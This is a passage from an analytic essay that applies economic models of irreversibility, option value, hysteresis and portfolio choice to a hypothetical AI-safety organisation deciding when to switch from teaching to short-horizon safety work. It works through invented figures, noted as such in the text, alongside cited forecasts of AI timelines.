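A probability of 0.533 corresponds to odds of 1.14. The signal multiplies the odds by 4, so switching requires odds of at least 1.14 / 4 = 0.286 beforehand, which is a probability of about 0.22. Staff who start below that should keep teaching even if the jump appears. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so his probability for four years can be no higher. An organisation that shares his view and has the example's payoffs can ignore this signal when deciding about its courses.

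Weak signals fail the same test even when the starting probability is higher. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 raised the staff's probability from 0.40 to only 0.44 by their own estimates. That is still inside the inaction band, so the score couldn't change their decision.

Several signals can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the staff start at 0.20 and expect to see two independent signals of the 80/20 kind within the year. Seeing only one would take them to 0.50 at most, which is too low for a delayed switch. Seeing both would take them to 0.80, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 16%. A switch would then gain 0.75 × 40 − 10 = 20 points, so the pair is worth 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. The staff should therefore value all the evidence they expect before their next decision as a set, allowing for any shared sources, which would make the signals less independent.

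### The extra charge on irreversible acts

Deciding whether to wait is harder when switching already looks worthwhile. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a standard comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards development if the government will learn more about the valley's value later. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax, an extra charge that the decision-maker adds to the cost of development. The charge equals the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to learn before deciding, given that one has not yet acted.

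Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) gives a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Mexico. The plant is perennial and resists several corn viruses, so breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop, but developing the land could have wiped it out. Under the paper's assumed figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, against $0.76 billion for preserving it. Preservation still has a quasi-option value of $0.33 billion, because research might show that the plant is worth far more than expected. The land should be developed only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

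The same reasoning applies to the training organisation if its probability of short timelines is 0.60. Switching today is then worth 100 × 0.60 − 40 − 10 = 10 points more than teaching, so a rule that counts only payoffs and switching costs recommends it. If the staff wait a year, there is a 56% chance that the signal appears and raises their probability to 0.857. A delayed switch would then gain 0.75 × 45.7 − 10 = 24.3 points. If the signal doesn't appear, they keep teaching and gain nothing:

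0.56 × 24.3 = 13.6

Waiting is better than switching today by 3.6 points, even though switching today is better than never switching. For this decision, the switch is effectively irreversible, because the staff would have no reason to return even if the signal didn't appear. Their probability would then be 0.27, and returning a year late would recover only about 9.5 points but would lose 10.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) splits the value of postponing, here 13.6 points, into two parts. Postponing the switch for a year without learning anything would be worth 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 5 points. Learning adds the other 8.6 points, which is the quasi-option value. The staff should wait if the two parts together exceed the 10 points from switching today. In finance, "option value" instead means the net advantage of being able to postpone, which here is 13.6 − 10 = 3.6 points. Traeger shows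 that both versions lead to the same decision, but anyone who subtracts the wrong one from the value of switching will count part of the value twice or leave it out.

All 8.6 points come from the 44% of cases in which the signal does not appear. In those cases, staff who wait avoid losing 10 points to the switch itself and a further 9.5 points in expected harm from it. In the other 56% they switch anyway, so the information gains them nothing and they start late. For an organisation about to switch, the value of waiting therefore depends on the chance of learning that it shouldn't.

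A positive quasi-option value doesn't rule out an irreversible act. If the staff's probability is 0.70, the quasi-option value is still 4.7, but switching now is worth 20 points and waiting is worth 17.2, so they should switch. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about land development in 1974. The economist A. Myrick Freeman later argued that the quasi-option value could be negative, but according to Fisher and Hanemann, he had confused it with the overall advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative.

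Two conditions limit the result. The first is that evidence has to arrive whether or not the organisation acts. Researchers can study wild plants without anyone building on their habitat, but an oil company may have to drill a well to learn whether there is oil. Evidence about timelines meets this condition, because AI companies will release new models whatever 20 teachers do. But if those teachers only wait, they will learn little about whether they can build safety measures that a company would use, which is an argument for trying some of the work on a small scale.

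The other condition is that the choice is all-or-nothing, or that benefits rise in proportion to how much one does. A full switch meets this condition because it is all-or-nothing. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as moving a few staff at a time, since 1980, when Larry Epstein published conditions under which the prospect of learning might not favour caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the real exceptions are special cases with little practical importance.

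### When inaction is the irreversible choice

Like switching, waiting can be hard to undo. Pollution is a clear example from environmental economics. If a government makes power stations install filters, it can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but if it waits, it can't quickly remove what the power stations emit in the meantime. The first irreversibility is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to act early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) calculates which is stronger in a simple case.

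In his example, a policy that ends the emissions costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of expected damage, so under a conventional analysis, the government should adopt it now. If the government instead waits ten years, it will know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and it will adopt the policy only if the damage is $30. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.24 billion in expected damage, so it is slightly better.

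Pindyck then makes a modest change, assuming that 1% of the pollution disappears each year instead of 2%. The policy costs the same, and the government would learn just as much by waiting. But because the pollution lasts longer, the added damage rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should now act at once instead of waiting.

For the training organisation, the equivalent of lasting pollution is a missed deadline, such as an AI company's choice of safety measures. At a probability of 0.60, waiting was worth 13.6 points on the assumption that a year's delay loses a quarter of the benefit of changing. If only 24 months remain for useful short-horizon work and the early-switch loss stays at 40, the value of waiting is instead:

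0.56 × (0.857 × 30 − 0.143 × 40 − 10) = 5.6

Switching today is still worth 10 points, so the staff should now switch immediately. The probability, the signal and the switching cost are the same as before.

People who want to keep the present strategy can easily miss this, because continuing to teach doesn't feel like a decision. They tend to call whatever is new "irreversible". The staff should ask what each option would leave them unable to do in a year's time.

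### What better timelines are worth to a funder

The training organisation's figures are invented. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (Cook, 2022) estimates the value of more accurate timelines with a more detailed model, though its inputs are also largely Cook's own guesses. It extends the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which estimates how fast funders should spend their money.

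Cook considers a funder who is unsure which of two distributions for the arrival of AGI is right. The short one has a median of 2027, with the middle half of its probability between 2025 and 2030. The medium one, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of 2039, with the middle half between 2030 and 2060. He calculates the best plan for each distribution, then how well that plan would do if the other were correct. He scores plans by the probability that AGI goes well, with later success counting slightly less.

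He does this in two models. In one, the funder decides how much money to spend each year on research and influence. The other is closer to the training organisation's choice: a group can build up its capacity, for instance by training and hiring, or use that capacity for work that reduces risk directly. These are his results when making AGI go well is moderately difficult:

| Model | Correct timelines | Success with the wrong plan | Success with the right plan | Gain from correcting the error |
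|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

In both models, it is worse to be wrongly confident in short timelines than in medium ones. The summary at the top of *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal* reverses this, giving a gain of 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. The table and the discussion after it agree with each other, so the summary probably has the two cases swapped.

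The difference is probably because early spending gives up growth. Money spent in the first few years earns no further returns, and people who work only on urgent problems don't train successors. If the two plans were the only choices, the losses in the table would imply a threshold for acting on short timelines of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.035), or about 0.56, in the money model and about 0.77 in the capacity model. Both are well above the training organisation's threshold of 0.40, which is lower because its staff assume that switching too late is the worse error.

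Smaller corrections are worth much less. When the funder's probability for the short distribution changes by less than 10 percentage points, Cook finds little or no gain from adjusting the plan, and even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little. One reason is that a funder can mix the two plans, so the best plan for 40% is already a fair plan for 60%. The training organisation has to choose one strategy or the other, but small changes also matter little to it, because the two strategies are worth almost the same near the threshold. At a probability of 0.45, switching from the wrong strategy to the right one gains only 5 points, minus whatever is lost in making the switch.

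Cook concludes that work on timelines could help most when people are already highly convinced that time is short, especially if they are giving up future capacity because of that belief. But he adds that urgent work often builds skills too, and he thought the AI safety community was spending too slowly even for medium timelines, so some extra haste would do little harm.

When he published his model in December 2022, a funder who believed the short distribution had about four years before its median, which was enough time to raise spending and see some results. That median is now next year, so his percentages shouldn't guide a decision in December 2026. Rerunning the model with new dates could change which error is worse. The finding about small changes is more likely to still hold, since it depends less on any particular year.

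### Whether the uncertainty will resolve in time

All these calculations assume that useful evidence will arrive in time to act on it, which Ord disputes in his essay for Forethought. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 years to 100, and he thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved "until the events are upon us". In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still expected transformative AI to be about a decade away. The interview also covers common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

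If he is right, waiting for certainty achieves little. Suppose each year of delay removes a quarter of the original benefit of switching, and the staff start with a 0.40 probability of short timelines and learn the truth only after three years. If timelines are short, switching would then gain 0.25 × 60 − 10 = 5 points, so certainty would be worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The noisy 80/20 signal is worth 6.4 points if it arrives after one year. Once delay has removed more than five-sixths of the benefit, certainty is worth nothing to the staff, because switching would lose more than it gained even if timelines were short.

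The past year supports part of Ord's claim. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing a video on why timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it. He thinks several of the main disputes remain open because nobody has clear evidence to settle them, including how far AI's performance on messy, real-world work lags behind its performance on well-specified tasks.

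Some of that movement in opinion had little to do with new evidence. Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and that it kept rising at the faster rate while people were becoming more pessimistic about AI. An organisation that waits for opinion to settle may wait a long time without learning anything.

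Even this autumn's stronger evidence, which moved many forecasts, left Erdil and Kokotajlo far apart. So Ord seems right that the staff shouldn't expect certainty in time to use it. But they could still learn something useful, because they only need to know which side of a threshold their probability is on. A signal that moves it to 0.73 or 0.14 can be enough to settle that, even if the date remains very uncertain.

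Some evidence will also arrive on a known schedule. If 2027 ends without the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, and no deliberate slowdown explains its absence, the staff should lower their probability that transformative AI will arrive by December 2030.

How much that news would help depends on what they are doing when it comes. If their probability is 0.40 and they are already teaching, a lower probability would not change what they do, so they have no reason to wait for it. If their probability is 0.60 and they are about to close the courses, the same news could keep them from making a serious mistake. They would still have to weigh that benefit against the year of short-horizon work they would lose by waiting if the superhuman researcher did arrive.

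## Setting separate thresholds for switching and for switching back

For the training organisation, waiting a year for one more signal was better than switching at once when the probability of short timelines was 0.60, but not when it was 0.70. The threshold for switching is therefore between these values, well above the 0.50 that the switching cost alone implies. An organisation that has already switched needs a separate threshold for reopening its courses, and the prospect of learning more lowers that threshold.

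Economists have a standard model for such pairs of thresholds, which comes from *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989).

### A firm that can enter and leave

The firm in Dixit's model is either idle or active. An active firm makes one unit a year, sells it at the market price P and pays a running cost. Entering the market costs k and leaving it costs l. The price moves up and down at random, and the firm always knows the current price.

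Let V₀(P) be the value of an idle firm at price P, including its option to enter later. Let V₁(P) be the value of an active firm, including its option to leave. The firm enters when the price rises to H and leaves when it falls to L. At each of these prices, the gain from changing state has to equal the cost, which gives two *value-matching* conditions:

V₁(H) − V₀(H) = k

V₀(L) − V₁(L) = l

Many pairs of prices satisfy these conditions, so the firm also needs two *smooth-pasting* conditions to find the best pair. They require the two values to rise equally steeply with the price at each threshold:

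V₁′(H) = V₀′(H)

V₁′(L) = V₀′(L)

If V₁ rose more steeply than V₀ at H, the firm could gain by waiting a moment, because it would enter with a larger profit if the price rose and could stay out if it fell. If V₁ rose less steeply, entering would already have been worthwhile at a slightly lower price. The slopes must therefore be equal for the firm to have nothing to gain from moving the threshold.

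In Dixit's central case, the running cost is 1 a year, entering costs 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. A firm that ignored the uncertainty would enter at a price of 1.10, its full cost, because a profit of 0.10 a year for ever is worth 4 at that interest rate. A firm that accounts for the uncertainty waits until the price reaches 1.47. At that price an active firm is worth about 22.5 and an idle one about 18.5, so the difference just covers the cost of entering.

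The firm loses money at any price below 1, but it stays until the price falls to 0.77 because it would have to pay 4 again to come back if the price recovered.

If the price rises from 1 to 1.5 and then falls back to 1, a firm that began idle will end up active. This is *hysteresis*, the failure of a change to reverse when its cause reverses. Between 0.77 and 1.47, what the firm should do depends on whether it was already active.

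Even small costs produce a wide band. If entering costs 0.4 instead of 4, the firm still doesn't enter until the price is 15% above its full cost, or leave until the price is 13% below its running cost. These gaps were 33% and 23% in the central case, so cutting the entry cost by nine-tenths only roughly halves them. An organisation with a small switching cost shouldn't assume that a single threshold is enough.

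*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses this reasoning to explain why real firms stay in business for long periods while losing money. Dixit concludes that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when the future is uncertain. Staff who keep teaching at a probability of 0.60 may therefore be acting sensibly, even though outsiders can't distinguish them from staff who dislike change.

### The training organisation's two thresholds

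The staff can find their own thresholds by comparing acting now with waiting for one more signal. As before, the 80/20 signal arrives in a year, and waiting for it loses a quarter of the benefit of changing strategy.

Switching now is worth 60 + 20p from the new work, minus the 10 points that the change costs:

Switch now: 50 + 20p

Staff who wait get 100 − 80p from teaching, and they switch next year only if the signal appears. That happens with probability 0.8p on short timelines, where switching gains 60 points before the delay loss, and with probability 0.2(1 − p) on long ones, where it loses 40. The option to switch next year is therefore worth:

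0.75 × [0.8p × 60 − 0.2(1 − p) × 40] − 10 × (0.2 + 0.6p) = 36p − 8

Adding this to the value of teaching gives:

Wait: 92 − 44p

The two are equal when 64p = 42, so the staff should switch if p is above 0.66.

Now suppose they switched some time ago and are thinking of going back. Returning now is worth 100 − 80p minus 10. If they wait, they return only if the signal fails to appear, and the same kind of calculation gives:

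Return now: 90 − 80p

Wait: 76 − 7p

These are equal when 73p = 14, so the staff should switch back if p is below 0.19. The inaction band has widened from 0.30–0.50 to 0.19–0.66.

The gap between the thresholds grew more at the top than at the bottom because the same evidence moves a probability near 0.5 further than one near 0 or 1. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024) models a buyer who is learning whether a new product is good. The buyer's probability q that it is good moves in proportion to q(1 − q), which is largest at 0.5. The same evidence therefore moves the training staff's probability more at 0.60 than at 0.20.

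The upper threshold depends heavily on how much of the benefit of switching is lost by waiting. If a year's delay loses half the benefit instead of a quarter, the threshold falls to 0.56. If it loses all of the benefit, the threshold falls back to 0.50, because the evidence would come too late to use. If it loses nothing, the threshold rises to 0.80. At that threshold, the staff's probability would still be 0.50 if the signal failed to appear, so no result would give them a reason to regret switching.

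The threshold for switching is also lower when switching back is easier. Xu and colleagues find that buyers make their first choice sooner when they can return the product for a small fee. If the training organisation would lose only 2 points by reopening its courses, instead of 10, its threshold for switching would fall from 0.66 to 0.61. This is another reason to keep in touch with former teachers, besides the points saved if the courses do reopen.

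The example assumes one further signal and uses thresholds of 0.19 and 0.66, but real staff will see more than one. Adding a second independent signal after another year, when half the benefit of changing course is gone, moves the thresholds only to about 0.22 and 0.64. The gap narrows slightly because staff who change course now could still change back if both signals pointed against the change.

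### Three rules, seven readings

Suppose the staff start by teaching and review their probability every three months. The table shows what they would do at each review under a single threshold of 0.40, the band based on switching costs alone, and the band that also allows for waiting.

| Probability | Single threshold, 0.40 | Band 0.30–0.50 | Band 0.19–0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Teach | Teach | Teach |
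| 0.45 | Switch | Teach | Teach |
| 0.38 | Return | Teach | Teach |
| 0.52 | Switch | Switch | Teach |
| 0.36 | Return | Short-horizon work | Teach |
| 0.44 | Switch | Short-horizon work | Teach |
| 0.70 | Short-horizon work | Short-horizon work | Switch |
| Switching costs | 50 points | 10 points | 10 points |

With the single threshold, the organisation changes strategy five times and loses 50 points, nearly as much as the 60 it would lose by teaching throughout if timelines are short. It also spends most of those 18 months learning work it will soon abandon.

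The two bands cost the same here, but the wider one delays the switch by nine months, from the fourth reading to the seventh. If timelines are short, a year's delay loses a quarter of the 60 points, so nine months loses about 11. If timelines are long, the nine-month delay saves about 7.5 points because the courses stay open for longer. At the fourth reading, the probability was 0.52, so the expected loss from teaching for another nine months was about 2 points.

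In return, the staff avoid a switch that they might have to reverse. If the last reading had been 0.15 instead of 0.70, an organisation using the narrower band would have closed its courses and then reopened them, losing 20 points, while one using the wider band would have taught throughout and lost none. In the sequence in the table, the staff accept a loss in exchange for this protection but never need it.

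That premium may also be too high for these readings. The thresholds of 0.19 and 0.66 assume strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 when the signal appears. The fall from 0.52 to 0.36 implies a ratio of about 0.5, which is much weaker evidence. It is not obvious whether weaker evidence should make the band wider or narrower.

### What noise does to the thresholds

Noisy evidence does not necessarily call for a more cautious, wider band, as a model in *A Brownian Optimal Switching Problem under Incomplete Information* (Olofsson, 2015) helps to show. A manager runs a plant that can be open or closed. An open plant earns a profit that changes randomly over time and can become a loss, a closed one earns nothing, and both opening and closing it cost money. Unlike Dixit's firm, the manager never sees the true profit, only readings of it with noise of size ε.

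Olofsson shows that the manager can replace the hidden profit with its expected value given all the readings so far, and then solve an ordinary switching problem for this estimate. At time t, the estimate moves tanh(t/ε) times as much as the true profit would. This factor is always below 1 and shrinks as the noise, ε, grows, so the estimate moves less when the readings are noisier. At t = 1, the estimate moves almost as much as the profit if ε is 1/16, about 76% as much if ε is 1, and only 12% as much if ε is 8.

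The same should be true of the training staff. They gave a high score on ARC-AGI-3 a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so seeing one should raise their probability from 0.38 to 0.42. If they raise it to 0.52 instead, they are misreading the evidence, and changing the thresholds is a poor way to correct that.

Olofsson also proves that less noise never lowers the manager's maximum expected profit. A manager with cleaner readings could always add noise to them and do as well as before. The loss from noise is at most about half the remaining time multiplied by the square root of ε, so halving this limit requires cutting the noise to a quarter.

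How much the noise matters depends on the estimate. In Olofsson's numerical example, the plant is open with one unit of time left. If the estimated profit is zero, raising ε from 1/16 to 8 lowers the plant's value from 2.29 to 0.06. If the estimate is well above zero, at 0.5, the same increase in noise lowers the value only from 5.65 to 5.00, because the manager will probably keep the plant open anyway.

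Xu and colleagues looked at what noise does to the thresholds themselves. In their model, the range of probabilities in which the buyer keeps learning gets narrower as the signals get noisier, and shrinks towards a single point as they become useless. There is no reason to wait for evidence that will say little. The training organisation's band behaves in the same way, except that it can't shrink below the 0.30–0.50 that the switching costs require:

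| Evidence expected in a year | Return below | Switch above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Signal appears 60% of the time if short, 40% if long | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Signal appears 80% of the time if short, 20% if long | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| The true answer | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Staff who expect only weak evidence should therefore switch at 0.54, not 0.66. If they have already discounted a noisy benchmark by giving it a low likelihood ratio, they shouldn't discount it again by requiring a higher probability before they act. A wider band is a sensible safeguard if they know their estimates fluctuate without good reason, but it will also delay them when the evidence is good.

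### More than two strategies

With two strategies, teachers should keep teaching over a single range of probabilities, which ends at 0.66. A third strategy can split this range in two. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) showed why in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, which corrected a later paper by Dixit about choosing between projects of different sizes.

In Décamps and colleagues' model, an investor can build a small gas power station or a large nuclear one, and the best choice depends on the price of electricity. Dixit had valued each project separately and picked the one whose option was worth more. Décamps and colleagues found that this method fails near the price at which the two stations are equally good. An investor who builds at that price gains nothing by choosing one over the other, but could soon learn which is better from a small movement in the price.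 So the investor should wait when the price is very low, build the gas station when it is moderately high, wait again when it is near the point where the two are equally good, and build the nuclear station when it is higher still.

The training organisation would face a similar choice if it could also run short courses for experienced engineers. Suppose these are worth 60 points if timelines are short and 85 if they are long, and cost 5 points to set up. Suppose too that the staff expect the weaker 60/40 signal in three months, and that waiting for it loses a sixteenth of the benefit of changing. They should then act as follows:

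- below 0.44, keep teaching
- from 0.44 to 0.64, move to the short courses
- from 0.64 to 0.68, keep teaching and wait
- above 0.68, switch to short-horizon work

Staff who are teaching at 0.66 should therefore wait. If their probability rises to 0.70, they should switch completely, and if it falls to 0.60, they should start the short courses. In the second case they give up the work that suits long timelines even though the evidence now points to longer timelines, because they were going to change course either way and needed the evidence only to decide which change to make.

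In this example, waiting gains only about a quarter of a point at 0.66, so the staff would lose almost nothing by overlooking the second waiting region. Overlooking it would matter more if setting up either alternative were expensive. Décamps and colleagues also found that the region can still exist when the investor can move from the small project to the large one later, and that having more projects to choose from can produce several such regions.

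### Do these models fit AI timelines?

Applying Dixit's percentages here is risky because the price in his model can keep fluctuating indefinitely, while the probability that transformative AI arrives by December 2030 must end at 0 or 1. Raising 0.50 by a third, the gap between 1.10 and 1.47, gives 0.67, which is close to the training organisation's threshold of 0.66 only by coincidence. With weaker evidence, the same organisation should switch at 0.54, as the table of signals shows. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that higher costs tend to widen the band whatever process drives the price, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on the process.

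A finance paper, *Optimal Trend Following Trading Rules* (Dai, Zhang and Zhu, 2011), is a closer match. It considers an investor who can't observe whether a stock market is rising or falling and has to infer it from prices. The investor buys when the probability of a rising market goes above one threshold and sells when it drops below a lower one. As in Dixit's model, tiny costs produce a wide band. With trading costs of only 0.1% each way, the thresholds are about 0.95 and 0.80, whereas an investor with no costs would be indifferent at 0.90.

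The result also suggests that the thresholds don't need to be accurate to the second decimal place. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, returns were only slightly better than those from their earlier model, in *Trend Following Trading Under a Regime Switching Model* (2010), even though the thresholds differed. They concluded that trading on the probability is fairly robust to such changes.

However, their hidden market keeps alternating between rising and falling, so the investor can expect to trade many times, about 41 times in a simulated 40 years. In the training organisation's example, the date is fixed but unknown, so its staff might switch once and return once, too few times for good and bad luck to average out.

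Hysteresis can also run in the opposite direction. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) describes a firm whose research might produce a discovery at any moment, which it would then have to sell at the current price. If the price is low, the firm may do best to stop the research while it is still profitable and resume when the discovery would be worth more. A safety group that gets only one chance to present its ideas to an AI company might similarly wait until the company is more receptive. But waiting only makes sense if the group will still have time to present its ideas later, and the argument doesn't apply to ordinary teaching, which students can benefit from every year.

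Dixit's model fits AI safety strategy worst in its treatment of time. His firm can enter the market in any year and then earn profits for ever, so its thresholds never change. Short-horizon work on AI safety has only until transformative AI arrives to make up for what was lost in switching to it. Yang and Jeon (2023), in *A Problem of Finite-Horizon Optimal Switching and Stochastic Control for Utility Maximization*, find the same limit for a worker who can pay to move to a better-paid job but has to retire on a fixed date. Suppose the move costs £10,000 and the new job pays £5,000 a year more. At 2.5% interest, their formula puts the last worthwhile time to move at just over two years before retirement. After that, the worker should stay put however attractive the new job is.

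The investor in Dai and colleagues' model, who has to sell everything at the end of the period, likewise never buys during at least the last eight days. *Trading VIX Futures under Mean Reversion with Regime Switching* (2016) reports a similar effect for futures contracts, where the waiting region expands sharply as expiry approaches.

To apply this to the training organisation, suppose again that the 60 points it could gain on short timelines run out evenly, this time over four years, while the 40 it would lose on long ones stay the same. If f is the fraction of the four years that is left, the thresholds from switching costs alone become:

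Switch if p > 50 / (60f + 40)

Return if p < 30 / (60f + 40)

The table adds the threshold for switching when the staff also expect the 80/20 signal in a year's time:

| Time left | Switch above, no more evidence expected | Switch above, signal expected in a year | Return below, no more evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 3 years | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
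| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 8 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With four years left, the threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.66 because a delay no longer reduces the harm of a mistaken switch. With eight months left, switching could gain at most 10 points, which only offsets the points lost by making the switch, so the staff should keep teaching even if they are certain that timelines are short.

The thresholds for switching back rise too, because staff who have switched gain less and less by continuing short-horizon work. These figures are probably too high, since they assume that courses closed for years could still recover all 40 points after reopening.

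Time therefore affects the upper threshold in two opposite ways. As the deadline gets closer, the staff have less reason to wait for evidence, which lowers the threshold towards the level set by switching costs. But that level is rising, and in this example the rise has the stronger effect. With two years left, the prospect of another signal no longer affects the threshold, because if the staff were at 0.71 and the signal appeared a year later, their probability would rise to 0.91, which is just the level they would need by then.

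## Choosing between a full switch and a divided portfolio

So far the training organisation has had to choose one strategy for all 20 people. It could instead divide them into a *portfolio*, keeping some in teaching and moving the rest to short-horizon work. Whether a portfolio does more good than a single strategy depends mostly on *returns to scale*, meaning how much each extra person adds as a team grows.

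### Constant and diminishing returns

If returns are constant, the twentieth person on a project adds as much as the first. Leaving aside the cost of moving, each person who goes from teaching to short-horizon work then changes the organisation's expected value by:

(100p − 40) / 20

At a probability of 0.45, each move gains a quarter of a point, so all 20 people should move, while at 0.35 each move loses a quarter of a point, so nobody should. The best choice changes from moving nobody to moving everyone at 0.40, where every division is worth the same 68 points.

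*Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same argument to donors, citing the economist Steven Landsburg. If the first dollar does the most good at a particular charity, the second should go there too, and so on until the money runs out. The argument fails when a gift is so large, or the charity so small, that later dollars achieve much less than the first.

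Returns could diminish for the training organisation as well. A small safety team would start with the most valuable measures, and a small school could take only the best applicants. A simple way to model this is with *logarithmic* returns, under which doubling a team always adds the same amount, whether it grows from 2 people to 4 or from 8 to 16. Let n be the number of people on short-horizon work, and weight the two teams by what is at stake on each timeline, 60 points if timelines are short and 40 if they are long. The staff then want the n that maximises:

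60p × ln(n) + 40(1 − p) × ln(20 − n)

One more person on short-horizon work adds about 60p / n points, and one more teacher adds about 40(1 − p) / (20 − n). If the first figure is larger, someone should stop teaching, and if the second is larger, someone should go back to it. At the best division the two are equal, which gives:

Best short-horizon share = 60p / (60p + 40(1 − p))

At a probability of 0.5, the share is 0.60, or 12 people, and one more person on either team would add 2.5 points. The table also includes a milder case, *square-root* returns, where a team must be four times as large to achieve twice as much.

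| Probability of short timelines | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 people | 6 people | 8 people (share 0.39) |
| 0.4 | Any number | 10 people | 10 people (share 0.50) |
| 0.5 | 20 people | 14 people | 12 people (share 0.60) |

The faster returns diminish, the less the probability of short timelines matters. If returns were constant, two colleagues who put it at 0.35 and 0.45 would disagree about all 20 jobs. If returns are logarithmic, one wants 9 people on short-horizon work and the other wants 11.

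The logarithmic formula shouldn't be taken too literally, because it makes the first person on any team infinitely valuable. Even at a probability of 1%, it assigns about a third of a person to short-horizon work. It also assumes that returns diminish noticeably within a group of 20. In a large field, 20 people may barely reduce the valuable work left to do, so returns could be close to constant. A funder with billions of dollars is much more likely to run out of good projects of one kind.

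### Teams that are too small

Returns can also increase, at least at first. Suppose each team needs 8 people just to keep running. The school needs a teacher for each subject and someone to handle admissions, and the safety team needs engineers, a security specialist and people who can work with AI companies. Only the people beyond the first 8 add to a team's results, so a team of 20 has 12 productive members and a team of 10 has 2.

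At a probability of 0.40, either strategy is worth 68 points if all 20 people work on it. Two teams of 10 would each achieve a sixth of that, for a total of about 23 points. Splitting the organisation would lose two-thirds of its value because just keeping the two teams going would take 16 of the 20 people.

University research groups provide some evidence on minimum team size. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) models a group's strength as the sum of its members' individual abilities and the benefits of working in pairs. Twenty people can form 190 pairs, but two separate teams of 10 can form only 90. In British research assessments, quality per person rose with group size, but more slowly above a certain size. The paper defines a field's *critical mass* as half that size.

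Later figures in *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) put critical mass at about 12 or 13 people in physics and in politics, between 10 and 11 in biology, and between 6 and 7 in applied mathematics. Two teams of 10 would be large enough in applied mathematics but too small in the other three fields. Computer science is probably the closest field to the organisation's short-horizon work, but its data fitted three different answers, equivalent to critical masses of roughly 6, 17 and 25.

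These are averages for academic groups, and good groups may be large partly because they attract people. Berche and colleagues stress that quality doesn't jump when a group reaches critical mass, and that some small groups do better than large ones. Larger groups also take more effort to organise. *Synergy, not size* (2025), a study of research teams, found a best team size only in disciplines where a measure of the gains from growth exceeded a measure of how fast the effort of organising people rises. The staff would do better to list the jobs that each team couldn't do without.

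Once the organisation has a minimum team size, it can check it against the formula. If each team needs at least 6 people, the logarithmic shares are feasible at any probability from about 0.22 to 0.61. If each needs 10, they are feasible only at exactly 0.40. If each needs more than 10, the organisation has to choose one strategy.

Some expertise is also hard to divide. If only one staff member understands how AI companies test their models, splitting that person's week between two teams may leave both without help when they need it. Public identity is another reason to choose one strategy, since funders and applicants may hesitate if they can't tell whether an organisation is a school or a safety contractor.

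Sometimes the two kinds of work undermine each other. A group that depends on AI companies' goodwill to get its safety measures adopted will find it awkward to teach students to criticise those companies. In his July interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord worried that people in AI safety might sacrifice their principles to appeal to whichever companies are ahead. If timelines are long, different companies may be ahead by the time it matters, and the students would still remember that the group had compromised.

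### Ord's collective portfolio and Campos's objection

Ord's essay for Forethought is the fullest recent argument for spreading effort across timelines. He thinks people should have broad timelines because well-informed experts disagree so much, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of them are wrong. His own 80% range is therefore wide, running from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

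When the distribution over timelines is broad, planning only for the most likely period is a mistake. Ord divides Kokotajlo's earlier forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A plan for the next term alone would therefore have a 65% chance of targeting the wrong period.

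Ord also argues that slow projects lose less value than people expect. On his figures, even a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

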